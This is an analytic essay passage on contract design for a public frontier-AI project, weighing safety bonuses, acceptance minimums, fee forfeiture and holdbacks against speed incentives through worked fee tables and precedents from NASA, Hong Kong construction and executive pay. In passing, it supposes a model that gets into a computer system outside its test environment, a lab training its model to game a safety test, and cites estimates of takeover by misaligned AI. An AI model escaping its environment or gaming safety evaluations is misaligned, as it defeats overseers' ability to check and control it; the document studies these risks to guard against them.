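The highway studies suggest that time incentives can work well when the contractor controls the pace, the buyer can inspect the result and the technology is familiar. Making more of a missile already in production may meet these conditions. The F-35 upgrade did not, and a new frontier model would probably meet only the first. A lab under pressure to deliver can nearly always finish sooner by testing less, and the project may not be able to tell from the finished model which tests the lab skipped.

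## How a safety bonus is traded away when it is one weight among several

If a project's managers worry that the lab will skip tests, the obvious way to pay for those tests is to add a safety score to the fee formula, alongside cost, delivery date and capability. Suppose the project scores the model's safety out of 100, pays the lab $0.4m for each point above a target and deducts the same for each point below it. The negotiators might have reached that rate by setting aside $40m for safety and dividing it by 100. The $40m is a quarter of the target fee, so it looks like a serious commitment.

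### The two-month test decision

Partway through the work, the lab's safety team proposes an extra programme of tests. It would cost $30m and delay delivery by two months. The team expects that fixing the faults it finds would raise the safety score by 20 points. The lab's managers work out what this would do to the fee:

| Effect of running the tests | Change in the lab's fee | Value to the project implied by the formula |
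|---|---|---|
| $30m of extra cost | −$9m | −$30m |
| Delivery two months later | −$30m | −$100m |
| 20 more safety points | +$8m | +$27m |
| Total | −$31m | −$103m |

The lab would lose $31m by running the tests, so it skips them, without cheating or misreading the contract. The contract implies that 20 points are worth about $27m to the project, which is the $8m bonus divided by the lab's 30 per cent share. The tests would cost the project $130m in money and delay, so at that valuation they are not worth running for the project either.

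If the 20 points are worth less than $130m, the lab made the right choice. If they are worth more, the project priced them at no more than about a fifth of what it should have. The lab gains from running the tests only if the safety bonus for those points reaches $39m, or $1.95m a point.

At the same prices, one month of early delivery pays as much as 37.5 safety points, and one capability point pays as much as 15. A lab that delivered two months sooner with a safety score of 10 instead of 80 would earn $2m more. Officials who sign this formula agree to that trade, though few would accept it if asked directly.

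The lab might run the tests anyway, to protect its reputation and because its employees care about the result. But the bonus would cover only about a fifth of what the tests cost the lab, and the managers would have to explain to shareholders why they gave up the rest.

### What makes the trade worse

Small changes in the contract or the circumstances can widen the lab's loss. The next table also includes two changes that should help.

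| Situation | Cost of the tests to the lab | Safety bonus | Net effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $39m | $8m | −$31m |
| The lab has already reached a cap on the safety bonus | $39m | $0 | −$39m |
| The score rises by 2 points instead of 20 | $39m | $0.8m | −$38.2m |
| Fixed-price contract, cost above $2,343m | $60m | $8m | −$52m |
| The lab gains another $10m a month from speed outside the contract | $59m | $8m | −$51m |
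| The project pays the whole cost of the tests | $30m | $8m | −$22m |
| The tests cause no delay | $9m | $8m | −$1m |

Once the safety bonus reaches its cap, the lab has no financial reason to look for the faults that remain.

A score that barely rises with the added safety has nearly the same effect. The tests might remove one rare but very dangerous behaviour, while most of the questions behind the score are about common, minor ones. The lab would then earn more by working on the common ones, since a bonus shifts effort from unmeasured work to measured work.

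The fixed-price case is the worst in the table. Above the point of total assumption, the lab pays the full $30m for the tests and still loses $30m for the delay. A job that has overrun by more than 17 per cent has probably had problems during training, and extra tests may be most useful on such a job.

Delay accounts for most of the loss in the original case. The lab would still lose $22m if the project paid for all safety testing. Even tests that took no extra time would not quite pay for themselves, because they cost $30m and their implied value under the contract is $27m.

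The $50m that the project puts on each month may also be too high, because some safety progress needs time more than money, for example when researchers outside the lab are working on the same faults. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how labs should divide their computing, finds that when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing, slower capability research gives that progress more time, while extra computing for safety helps relatively little. If that is right, a model finished early is less safe in ways that a test budget cannot fully make up for. The project should subtract this loss from the value of a month before it sets the speed bonus.

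### The fee beside the lab's revenue

The invented fee is small compared with what a leading lab earns elsewhere. Anthropic had revenue of $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185m a day, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The whole $160m target fee is less than a day of that revenue, and the $8m safety bonus is about an hour of it. OpenAI had revenue of $10bn in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the target fee is about a day and a half of its revenue.

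These comparisons with revenue make the fee look less important than it is, because revenue is not profit. Anthropic lost $23.3bn in that quarter, and a company losing money might value $160m on top of its repaid costs. The test decision depends on how much the lab would lose elsewhere by finishing two months later.

That loss could easily exceed the $39m. By the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81bn a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Two months' sales at that rate are $13.5bn. If a lab of this size lost 1 per cent of that because its rivals got ahead, it would lose $135m of revenue. Even if serving those customers would have cost two-thirds of that revenue, the lab would be $45m worse off. The safety bonus would then have to reach $84m before the tests paid off.

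This applies only if the lab can sell the model or use what it learned from the project in its own products. A project could forbid the sale, but it could hardly stop engineers from remembering what they learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general problem that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the result a race to the bottom and argues that the pursuit of market dominance distorts safety choices in much the same way as the risk of insolvency.

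### Who can price the harm

The simplest reply is that the project valued safety too low and only needs to give it a heavier weight. If it valued the 20 points at $200m, the pricing rule would set the bonus at $60m, or $3m a point. The lab would then run the tests and gain $21m, and the project would get safety it values at $200m for $130m in money and delay, before the change in fee.

The reply is right for some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A safer model makes fewer costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. But the supplier collects only part of the benefit in fees, so it may invest too little in safety. A bonus could make up the difference, because such mistakes are frequent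 enough to count and somebody can estimate what each one costs. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

For a catastrophe, the project needs to know how much the tests reduce its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, which would be low for one that killed millions of people. The pricing rule gives these bonuses for the test programme:

| Reduction in the probability of a catastrophe | Value to the project | Correct bonus | Does the lab run the tests? |
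|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10m | $3m | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100m | $30m | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000m | $300m | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000m | $3,000m | Yes |

The tests are worth running if they reduce the probability by more than about 1.3 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of one test programme that closely. Even estimates of the overall danger vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a scenario that puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent if labs develop at full speed, a forecasting group that gave 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures describe different events over different periods, and dividing any of them among individual models and tests would be guesswork.

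The lab is badly placed to set the price because most of the harm would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A public project has more reason to count harm to its own citizens, and an international one has more reason to count harm to everyone else. But officials with the right motive may still not know which row of the table they are in.

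### Whether the fee can hold the price

Suppose the project settles on a reduction of 1 in 1,000 and a bonus of $300m for the 20 points. That is $15m a point, the same as a month of early delivery. At that rate, the full 100 points would come to $1,500m, which is three-quarters of the target cost and more than nine times the target fee.

American buyers are used to much smaller fees. For research under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the law caps the fee at 15 per cent of the estimated cost, according to the Department of Defense's 2016 guidance. That would be $300m here. The invented contract is of a different type, but a fee pool five times that size would be hard to defend to whoever must approve it.

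The project could make most of the $1,500m a penalty, to avoid paying it out to a lab that does well. A company with $17bn of quarterly revenue could probably survive the loss, but it seems unlikely to sign a contract that offers a $160m target fee and puts many times that at risk on a test score. It would ask for a much higher target fee, refuse the job, or insist on a target score it was sure to reach.

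A lab that caused $1 trillion of damage could not cover it from its fee or its assets, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to collect. A safety bonus therefore has to reward a score given before any catastrophe, and it works only as well as that score measures safety.

### What a heavier weight would reward

Suppose the lab could also gain 20 points on the safety score by training the model on questions like those in the test. This would cost $5m, of which the lab would pay $1.5m. It would take no extra time and leave the model no safer.

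| Price of a safety point | Gain from the real tests | Gain from training to the test |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4m | −$31m | $6.5m |
| $1.95m | $0 | $37.5m |
| $3m | $21m | $58.5m |
| $15m | $261m | $298.5m |

At every price, the lab is $37.5m better off training to the test than running the real tests. A heavier weight cannot close that gap, because it raises both rewards by the same amount. It might lead the lab to do both if the scale has room for another 20 points, but the project would then pay twice and still not know which half of the improvement was real.

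The project may not be able to check afterwards, either. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of how well they work in the long run.

The light weight is still a poor choice. At $0.4m a point, the lab trains its model to score well on the test and skips the real safety programme, which is the worst combination for the project. A heavier weight would be a clear improvement if the score were hard to manipulate and closely tied to real safety.

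### More safety work and the same reward for speed

A heavier weight on safety would also leave the lab with as much reason to hurry as before. Gan's model shows why this matters. In it, three labs divide their computing between customers, capability research and safety research as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three, but a lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

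In the main scenario, each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing for safety and 50 per cent for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If every lab has to use 25 per cent for safety, the probability falls only to 53.6 per cent, because the labs raise capability research to 75 per cent, all their remaining computing. If the labs also have to follow a common rule on capability research, the probability is 4.1 per cent.

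In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the three labs would require if they decided together. About 94 per cent of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the multiple falls from 33 to about 7. The common rule achieves its very low risk by nearly halting capability research. At the original safety spending, a common rule that can delay the labs by no more than a year reduces the probability from 75 to 47 per cent. Labs in the model must do the extra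 safety work and are not paid for it, so the model does not test safety bonuses.

Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to keep a project's speed bonus and add a larger one for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) raises the same concern with a different model, in which two firms each choose how fast to develop and a disaster becomes possible once capability exceeds safety. In one version, racing at full speed remains a stable outcome even though safety can advance almost as fast as the firms can develop.

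Gan applies the argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits of safety but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

A contract with a single lab also has a limited effect on overall risk. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that all three would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, just over a quarter of the reduction from slowing all three. Even a perfectly priced safety bonus would therefore improve the world's safety less than the safety of the one model it covers.

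### Whether safety should ever be traded

Despite these problems, a project has to trade away some safety. If it refused every such trade, it could never deliver a model, because another round of tests can always find something. Suppose that a tenth round would cost the project $130m in money and delay, and would reduce the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. The benefit is worth $1m, but a project that refused every trade would have to pay for that round and every later one.

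Real projects have always accepted some danger. The US Army could have avoided the danger of testing its first aeroplane only by not buying one. It accepted that people might die in the trials, and after Selfridge was killed it let them resume the next year.

Delay isn't always safer. If the project's model is late, its users may turn to a less careful competitor's. In Gan's model, slowing down helps because the labs learn more about safety in the extra time. Without that learning, a slower pace would increase the danger by lengthening the period of exposure. A two-month delay might be well worth it if the time is spent on tests, but it might achieve nothing if the finished model is just waiting for approval.

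The claim is more convincing as an objection to who makes the trade. When the project sets a requirement, it openly decides how much safety to buy. It might require a safety score of 80, knowing that the last 20 points will probably take $30m and two months. Member governments and outside experts can object before anyone signs, and the labs can allow for the work in their bids.

A few managers make a similar decision months later when the lab skips the tests to protect its speed bonus, and the project may never learn that anyone proposed the tests. Hildebrandt accepts that even government staff who follow a contract closely may not see the detailed trade-offs that the contractor's engineers make. The Department of Defense tells buyers to think carefully before using competing incentives, because the contractor controls how to pursue them once it has the contract and may not share the buyer's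 priorities. One of its examples is a missile that will take longer to build and test if it has to fly further and hit more accurately.

Formula fees let the contractor decide privately how to trade one goal against another, which is normally an advantage because the contractor knows its own costs best. This works for a weapon's reliability, where the buyer can calculate the value, measure the result, and bears most of the loss if it sets the wrong price. The project can neither value nor measure a frontier model's safety well, and most of the people at risk are not parties to the contract.

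Formally, the project also made its choice openly when it agreed to $0.4m a point. But the contract does not state the $27m that this implies for 20 points, and the lab can make any trade it finds at that price, including a score of 10 in return for two months. Officials can think through a single required score much more easily than all the combinations that a price allows.

Requirements also have a drawback. If the last 20 points need $300m and eight months, the lab cannot decide on its own to settle for 15. It has to ask the project for a change, which takes time, and the project may agree too readily if it is already late, as the F-35 programme did when it accepted aircraft that could not fight. But the people who make that decision will at least be answerable to the public, and they will know what they are giving up.

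## Contract terms that keep safety out of the trade

A project can use six kinds of contract term to stop a lab from trading safety for speed and capability. Some stop putting a price on safety. Others raise that price or reduce what the lab gains by neglecting safety. The two-month test programme provides a way to compare them. Suppose the tests would raise the model's safety score from 60 to 80. Running them would cost the lab $39m in fee, with $9m for its share of the $30m bill and $30m for the delay.

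All six terms replace the bonus of $0.4m a point. For the terms that put fee at risk, assume the project moves the $40m set aside for that bonus into the target fee. A lab that hits every target then has $200m to lose.

### A minimum requirement for acceptance

The simplest term is the one the Army used for the Wrights' landings. The project refuses to accept any model that scores below 80:

fee = the usual formula if the safety score is at least 80; no delivery and no fee until then

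A lab with a score of 60 can't save two months by skipping the tests, because the project would not count the model as delivered. The lab has to raise its score by 20 points, and each month of delay costs it $15m.

If the lab knows about the requirement before it bids, it can plan for the tests. Raising the target cost by $30m and moving the delivery date by two months removes the whole $39m loss. The lab then bears only the cost of tests that nobody foresaw.

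The *FAR Overhaul* text ties the fee only to targets, so a buyer whose contractor misses a minimum should reject the product instead of reducing the fee. The contract-type rules that NASA (2025) issued in December also require any formula with deductions to state a level below which performance is unacceptable.

The main weakness is that the buyer may not enforce the required score. Suppose the model scores 72 when the contract requires 80, and is already three months late. Holding out for the remaining eight points may cost the project another $50m or $100m in delay, so the buyer's officials will be tempted to accept 72.

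A project can make waivers harder to get. NASA's standard clause on major safety breaches goes into every contract worth $500,000 or more. NASA's *Revision to Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 26* (2026) lets a contracting officer leave it out only if someone more senior approves and the officials responsible for safety and security agree. A project could require the same approvals to waive the minimum for any model that falls below it, so that nobody responsible for the delivery date could grant the waiver alone.

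### A safety condition on the fee

Under a safety condition, the project may still accept the model, but the lab forfeits fee if the project finds a breach of the safety terms:

fee = the usual formula, less $200m if the project finds a breach

The lab's managers will compare the $39m the lab would save by skipping the tests with the $200m it might lose. If the tests would rule out a breach, the lab gains by running them only if it thinks the project has more than about a 20 per cent chance (39 ÷ 200) of catching a breach.

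That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the lab loses money only if several things happen. Suppose the untested model has an even chance of a serious fault, the project has an even chance of finding it, and officials enforce the forfeiture four times out of five. The combined probability is exactly 20 per cent, which gives the lab barely enough incentive to run the tests.

Tests are also imperfect. If they cut the probability of forfeiture from 30 to 15 per cent, the lab could expect about $137m with them and $140m without them, so it would skip the tests.

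The threshold depends on how much fee is really at stake:

| Situation | Saved by skipping the tests | Fee at risk | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab on target, whole fee at risk | $39m | $200m | 20% |
| Lab also gains $10m a month from speed outside the contract | $59m | $200m | 30% |
| Cost has reached $2,300m, whole remaining fee at risk | $39m | $110m | 35% |
| Only one of four periods' fee at risk | $39m | $50m | 78% |
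| Only the $40m set aside for safety at risk | $39m | $40m | 98% |

The third row is awkward for the project because a lab that has overrun has less fee left to lose, so the condition is weakest on jobs that have gone badly.

NASA has applied such a condition to award fees since it issued the interim rule *Risk Management* (2000). Under the general American rule, only overall performance counts, so a good result on cost could make up for a bad one on safety. Under NASA's rule, officials can rate the whole period unsatisfactory after a major breach of safety or security, whatever the other scores, and the contractor then earns no award fee for that period.

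For a product such as a spacecraft, NASA normally judges the contractor's whole performance again at the end, with the entire fee available, so a contractor could recover what it lost in a bad period. To prevent this, NASA permanently removes that period's money from the total. With $200m spread evenly over four periods, the contractor could earn at most $150m after one breach. The $50m loss, shown in the fourth row of the table, would persuade the invented lab to run its tests only if detection was likely.

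NASA's clause also makes safety a material part of the contract, so NASA may terminate for default after a major breach. Termination is a harsher sanction than a financial penalty, but an agency that badly needs the spacecraft may hesitate to use it, which is one reason to have a financial penalty as well.

The clause defines a major safety breach mostly by harm that has already happened. It covers an accident that kills someone, causes the mission to fail or does at least $1m of damage, along with wilful or repeated violations cited by workplace safety inspectors. Such events are fairly easy to establish. A frontier model could contain a dangerous fault for months before it hurt anyone, so an AI project would also need to define breaches that can be found before they cause harm.

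Many company boards have faced the same design problem in tying executives' bonuses to safety. At SP AusNet, an Australian utility, executives could not earn long-term awards when fatalities occurred, according to the investor network PRI. Such strict conditions appear to be unusual.

In *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?*, the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates looked at Australia's 100 largest listed companies in the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Nine companies reported deaths and cut executives' annual bonuses, by 10 to 30 per cent, most commonly 10 per cent. Three of the nine used a condition that a death triggers automatically, but it affected only the safety part of the bonus. Guerdon's *It has been a bad year for fatalities* covers another group, in which 10 of 14 companies cut bonuses after a death and none took the whole bonus away.

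Leniency may be justified, since an executive may have had little to do with a particular death. But even if the project were certain to discover that the hypothetical lab had skipped the tests, a 10 per cent cut would cost the lab $20m, about half of what it saves by skipping them. The last row of the table shows a condition on the safety part alone. That part is still a weight in the formula, and the lab can give it up in return for speed.

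### A safety factor on the whole fee

A safety factor multiplies everything else the lab has earned by a number between 0 and 1. The simplest version divides the score by 100:

fee = (safety score ÷ 100) × (the usual formula)

A lab that runs the tests keeps 80 per cent of its fee, rather than the 60 per cent it would keep if it skipped them, but the full fee is $39m smaller.

| Fee before the factor, without the tests | Lab skips the tests | Lab runs the tests | Gain from running them |
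|---|---|---|---|
| $230m (cost $1,900m) | $138.0m | $152.8m | $14.8m |
| $200m (cost $2,000m) | $120.0m | $128.8m | $8.8m |
| $110m (cost $2,300m) | $66.0m | $56.8m | −$9.2m |

As with the safety condition, the incentive weakens when the fee is small, so a lab that runs the tests when it is on target skips them when it has a large overrun.

The factor reduces the lab's share of cost and its other bonuses by the same proportion, so their implied values don't change. At a factor of 0.8, a month of early delivery earns the lab $12m instead of $15m, and a dollar saved earns it 24 cents instead of 30. Dividing the monthly bonus by the lab's share of each dollar saved gives an implied value of $50m a month in both cases. But a lower factor also gives the lab less reason to save money, and a factor near zero gives it almost none.

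The lab can also still trade safety for speed. With a $200m fee and a safety score of 80, it could deliver a month early, let the score fall by about five and a half points and be no worse off. Under the original bonus, delivering a month early offset a loss of 37.5 points, so the multiplier is a large improvement. But a multiplier cannot rule out such trades entirely. The lab would also still earn more by training the model to the test than by running the real tests.

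A factor that reduces the fee for poor safety should apply only when the fee is positive. If a lab had lost $200m on a fixed-price incentive contract, a factor of 0.5 would halve the loss, so poor safety would save the lab $100m.

The closest precedents again come from executive pay. Guerdon Associates' *ESG measures in mining companies unearthed and compared globally* reports that most Australian and Canadian mining companies gave environmental, social and governance measures a weight in executives' annual bonuses. Half of the British companies did this and also used the measures as a modifier on the overall result. Guerdon thinks the British approach may expose more of the bonus to these measures. The report compares pay schemes, not accident records, so it doesn't show that modifiers make mines safer.

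### Paying for safety work separately

The previous two terms try to make skipping the tests expensive. The project can instead make running them free. It repays approved safety work in full, leaves that cost out of the comparison with the target, and stops the delivery clock while the work goes on:

fee = target fee + 0.30 × (target cost − actual cost + approved safety cost) + $15m × (months early + approved safety months) + $6m × points above target

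The $9m and $30m charges both disappear. The lab neither gains nor loses fee by running the tests, so its concern for its reputation, or its staff's concern about the model, can decide whether it runs them. A lab that gains $10m a month from speed elsewhere still loses $20m, because the project can pause the contract's schedule but can't hold back the lab's competitors.

The main risk is that the lab will relabel ordinary work as safety work. If it moved $100m of routine engineering into the safety account, its fee would rise by $30m. Each month of ordinary delay it described as testing would be worth $15m to it. The boundary between the two is unclear even to an honest lab, because some training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful.

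Hong Kong's government has dealt with a similar problem in construction since the 1990s. Under its old contracts, builders had to cover safety within their general prices, so nobody could tell how much a builder had allowed for it, and the cheapest bid might be the one that allowed the least. According to the Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Pay for Safety Scheme* (2018), officials began a trial of the scheme on three contracts after a decision in January 1993 and extended it to many more in 1996.

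Officials list safety activities in the contract and set nearly all the prices themselves, so bidders cannot compete by cutting safety. The list includes a safety plan, a safety officer, training and a weekly site safety walk. The builder is paid for each item only after doing the work. For example, payment for attending a safety committee meeting is due only once the builder has completed the follow-up actions. Payments continue even if the builder causes a delay, to keep safety work going.

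Chan, Chan and Choi (2010) report in *An empirical survey of the benefits of implementing Pay for Safety Scheme* that about 2 per cent of the contract price is set aside for safety. On the invented contract that would be $40m, enough for the $30m tests. Fixed prices for listed activities also limit relabelling, because the lab can claim for an outside team's attack on the model only after the team has carried it out.

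Hong Kong's construction accident rate fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2007, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the scheme. The figure covers the whole industry, including private sites that mostly did not use the scheme, and the government introduced several other safety measures in the same period. Chan and colleagues cite a government review in which contracts in the scheme generally had better safety records than similar contracts outside it. That comparison is more useful, though the builders may have differed in other ways.

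A later survey of people who had worked under the scheme, *Potential difficulties in applying the Pay for Safety Scheme (PFSS)* (2012), found that the main complaints were the paperwork needed for payment, complicated contract documents with a lengthy assessment process, and over-tight schedules that led to rushed jobs. The last complaint suggests that repaying the cost of safety work does not remove time pressure, so the project should also pause the schedule during that work.

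A list written in advance can't include tests that nobody has thought of yet, such as those the lab's safety team proposes halfway through, so the contract needs a quick way to add them. A NASA clause for work done at least partly on federal sites lets the contracting officer order further reasonable safety measures. The contractor may then be entitled to an equitable adjustment, a change in the price or schedule to reflect the added work. An AI project could use the same procedure and let the lab's safety staff propose tests directly.

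### Holding back part of the fee until after delivery

Some faults appear only when people use the product. The project can hold back part of the fee for a fixed period and keep it if a serious fault appears:

fee = the usual formula, with $100m payable two years after delivery if no serious fault has appeared

The lab runs the tests if they reduce the probability of such a fault appearing within two years by more than 39 ÷ 100, or 39 percentage points. A cut from 50 to 10 per cent is just enough to justify them. But a lab that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year would value the $100m at only $83m at delivery, so it would skip the tests. It would also want a higher target fee to make up for the wait.

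NASA has a strong precedent for judging a product after delivery. For most hardware contracts above $25m that specify results, it requires a technical performance incentive based on how the product works after acceptance. The contractor earns money for performance above a standard level set in the contract, and usually pays some back for performance below it. For the first two units of a new design under an award-fee contract, a total failure can cost the contractor all the award fee it has earned. Under other cost-reimbursement contracts, the deduction can't exceed the total fee earned.

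NASA (1998) normally set the standard level at the minimum requirement, so a contractor earned a bonus for anything better. NASA's current rule normally sets it at the target, so a product that is merely acceptable loses fee. An AI project should probably copy the current rule, since a model that only just passes its safety tests does not justify a bonus.

The wait can last for years. Edwards (2024), in *Postscript*, a commentary on government contract law, gives the example of a group of military communications satellites with a 14-year life. The contractor owed money back if a satellite fell short in its first ten years, and could offset those losses with good performance in the last four.

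This works for a satellite because the operator soon notices when it stops transmitting. The most dangerous faults in an AI model may not appear within two years, or may first appear in a disaster that no fee could cover. When something goes wrong, the lab may blame the people who adapted or misused the model, and it may be right. A holdback is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate faults.

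### Dropping the speed and capability bonuses

The last option leaves safety alone and removes its competitors. The project sets a minimum capability and a latest delivery date, and pays only for cost:

fee = target fee + 0.30 × (target cost − actual cost)

If the lab still has two months left before the latest date, the tests cost it $9m instead of $39m. A lab that gains $10m a month elsewhere loses $29m by running them. Neither lab has a financial reason to run the tests, so the contract needs another term alongside this one. Paying for the tests separately would remove the $9m cost.

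The project gives up improvements worth more than they cost. In the earlier example, the lab overspent by $300m to deliver four months early with ten extra capability points, and the project had a net gain of $70m. Without the bonuses, the lab would lose $90m of its fee by doing this and gain nothing from the contract in return.

Paying nothing for speed loses less if the lab has its own reasons to hurry. If the lab gains $10m outside the contract for each month it saves, and pays only 30 cents of each dollar spent, it would save any month that costs less than $33m even without a bonus. With the full $15m bonus, it would save any month that costs up to $83m. The project only wants to save months that cost less than $50m. Paying nothing for speed is therefore the smaller mistake, because the project misses worthwhile months that cost $33m to $50m but avoids wasteful ones that cost $50m to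 $83m.

Paying only for cost is also nothing new, because most of the Pentagon's incentive contracts already do.

Some research on executives suggests that pressure to hit financial goals harms safety. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* describes a study of American injury data and companies' accounts. In companies that met or just beat investors' profit forecasts, the researchers linked more injuries to discretionary spending, which includes oversight and training, and to higher output per employee. They concluded that managers were cutting safety-related spending to reach the forecast.

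That pattern could have other causes. A change in American accounting rules in 2005 gives somewhat better evidence, because the rule makers were not trying to affect safety. Companies had to count share-based pay as an expense, and they gave their chief executives fewer stock options. Monika Tarsalewska, one of the researchers who studied the change, told HR Grapevine (2025) that workplace safety and compliance improved as a result. Stock options reward risk-taking as well as performance, so the finding does not apply directly to a bonus for early delivery. But it suggests that removing a reward can improve safety without adding a safety bonus.

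### The six terms compared

| Term | The two-month test decision | Main failure | Strongest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement for acceptance | The lab must run the tests or find the points another way | A project that is already late waives the minimum | The Army's landing test for the Wrights |
| Safety condition on $200m of fee | The lab runs them if the chance of detection is above about 20% | Breaches are hard to find and worth hiding | NASA's rule on major breaches |
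| Safety factor on the whole fee | A lab on target gains $8.8m by running them | Speed can still buy safety, and a lab with a small fee has little to lose | Modifiers in British mining bosses' bonuses |
| Separate payment and a stopped clock | Running them costs the lab no fee | The lab relabels ordinary work as safety work | Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme |
| $100m held back for two years | The lab runs them if they cut the chance of a visible fault by more than 39 points | The worst faults may appear too late or only in a disaster | NASA's incentives after delivery |
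| No speed or capability bonus | Running them costs the lab $9m | The project loses worthwhile improvements, and the lab may hurry anyway | Cost-only incentive contracts |

A minimum requirement and separate payment look like the best pair for a frontier model. Neither depends on how likely the lab thinks it is to be caught, and both work for a lab with little fee left. Each also makes up for the other's main weakness, because the requirement gives the lab a reason to do the safety work and the separate payment keeps it from losing fee by doing so. A condition on the fee is still useful for faults that the lab hides from the acceptance tests. The safety factor adds least, because it is another way of giving safety a heavier weight.

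### Near misses and the reason to hide them

Any pass-or-fail term has the same defect that makes all-or-nothing cost bonuses unwise. If the required score is 80, a lab that has reached 80 gains nothing from reaching 85. This matters less for safety than for cost if the project has set the requirement at the level it wants, because it has already decided that five more points are not worth paying for. But the project will often be unsure of the right level, and it would like the lab to fix faults that are cheap to fix. If the project pays separately for approved safety work, the lab can at least fix them without losing fee.

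The more serious problem is concealment, because a forfeiture heavy enough to persuade a lab to run its tests also gives it a reason to hide the results. Suppose the lab's engineers discover that the model got into a computer system outside its test environment but did no damage. If the lab would forfeit $200m by reporting this, and the project has a 20 per cent chance of finding out anyway, staying silent has an expected cost of only $40m. Raising the forfeiture to $400m raises the lab's expected saving from silence from $160m to $320m.

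Employers have had this problem with bonuses tied to injury counts. If every worker on a site gets a bonus after a month with no reported injuries, anyone who reports a hurt hand loses the whole team its bonus. SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* argues that many managers overlook this effect. A US workplace safety rule that took effect at the end of 2016 prohibits employers from discouraging injury reports by workers.

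Under-reporting also makes it hard to judge such bonuses. Chan and colleagues quote a 1989 review in which every study found that incentives improved safety or reduced accidents, at least in the short term. Where the studies relied on reported accidents, part of the improvement may have come from more accidents going unreported. Hong Kong's scheme is less exposed to this problem because it pays for activities such as training, and a builder doesn't lose those payments by reporting an accident.

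Graded penalties are one way to reduce the incentive to hide faults. The lab might forfeit $200m for a score below 70, $100m for 70 to 79 and nothing for 80 or more. Hiding a fault that lowers the score from 80 to 78 then saves the lab $100m, instead of the $200m it would save under a single cutoff at 80. The US Department of Energy already scales its contractors' fee reductions to the seriousness of a safety failure. Graded penalties do let the lab trade some safety for speed again, so each step must be large compared with the speed bonus. A lab would have to deliver almost seven months sooner to make up for losing $100m.

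The project can also encourage the lab to disclose breaches. If the lab forfeits $20m for a breach it reports and $200m for one it hides that is later discovered, it gains by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. If it forfeits nothing for a reported breach, it gains by reporting whenever there is any chance of discovery. American nuclear regulators similarly give credit to operators that identify their own violations.

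With full protection, a lab could skip the tests, wait for trouble and then report it without penalty. One compromise is to protect only faults that the lab reports before delivery and near misses that harmed nobody. The lab would still have to fix the fault before the project accepted the model. If the contract also excluded repair time from the schedule, the lab would not lose its speed bonus by reporting honestly.

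NASA's terms come close to this arrangement. On federal sites, NASA normally requires contractors to report close calls immediately and to give investigators access to employees and relevant information. A close call that involves no death, major damage or serious violation does not meet the definition of a major breach, so reporting it should not forfeit the award fee. Access to employees also makes concealment riskier, because the people who saw the event often aren't the ones who would lose the fee.

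### When a deduction becomes a penalty

A forfeiture is useless if a court will not enforce it. American contract law lets an injured party recover reasonable damages for a breach, but it does not let the parties agree on a punishment. Edwards examines a 2024 decision in which a Pentagon contractor successfully challenged its deductions on this ground.

The contractor, Red Bobtail Transportation, carried cargo for the US military in Afghanistan. Each job had separate dates for placing the truck, loading and delivery, and each missed date generally cut the payment by 25 per cent. The government deducted more than $100,000 for late deliveries. The company argued that the deductions were not a reasonable measure of the government's loss. The government replied that they were a negative performance incentive, which federal rules allow.

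The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled that the deductions were an unenforceable penalty. Its decision does not bind later cases, and the board added that similar terms might be acceptable with better arguments. Edwards finds the reasoning unclear and notes that the contract never mentioned an incentive.

Edwards advises making a negative incentive a lost opportunity to earn more. The contractor should start with a low price for minimally acceptable work and earn more as its performance improves, much as the Wrights did for speed. He would avoid deductions from invoices and demands for repayment, and would not use an incentive to punish work that fails a requirement. NASA's repayment terms are doubtful by that standard, though he accepts that agencies have used negative incentives for decades without much trouble.

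The invented contract can follow this advice without changing the amounts much. Instead of deducting $200m after a breach, the project can pay the lab that $200m only if the model meets a safety target above the minimum for acceptance. The project can hold the $100m for two years before releasing it, so that it never has to ask for the money back. It can still refuse to accept an unsafe model, because refusal is not a deduction.

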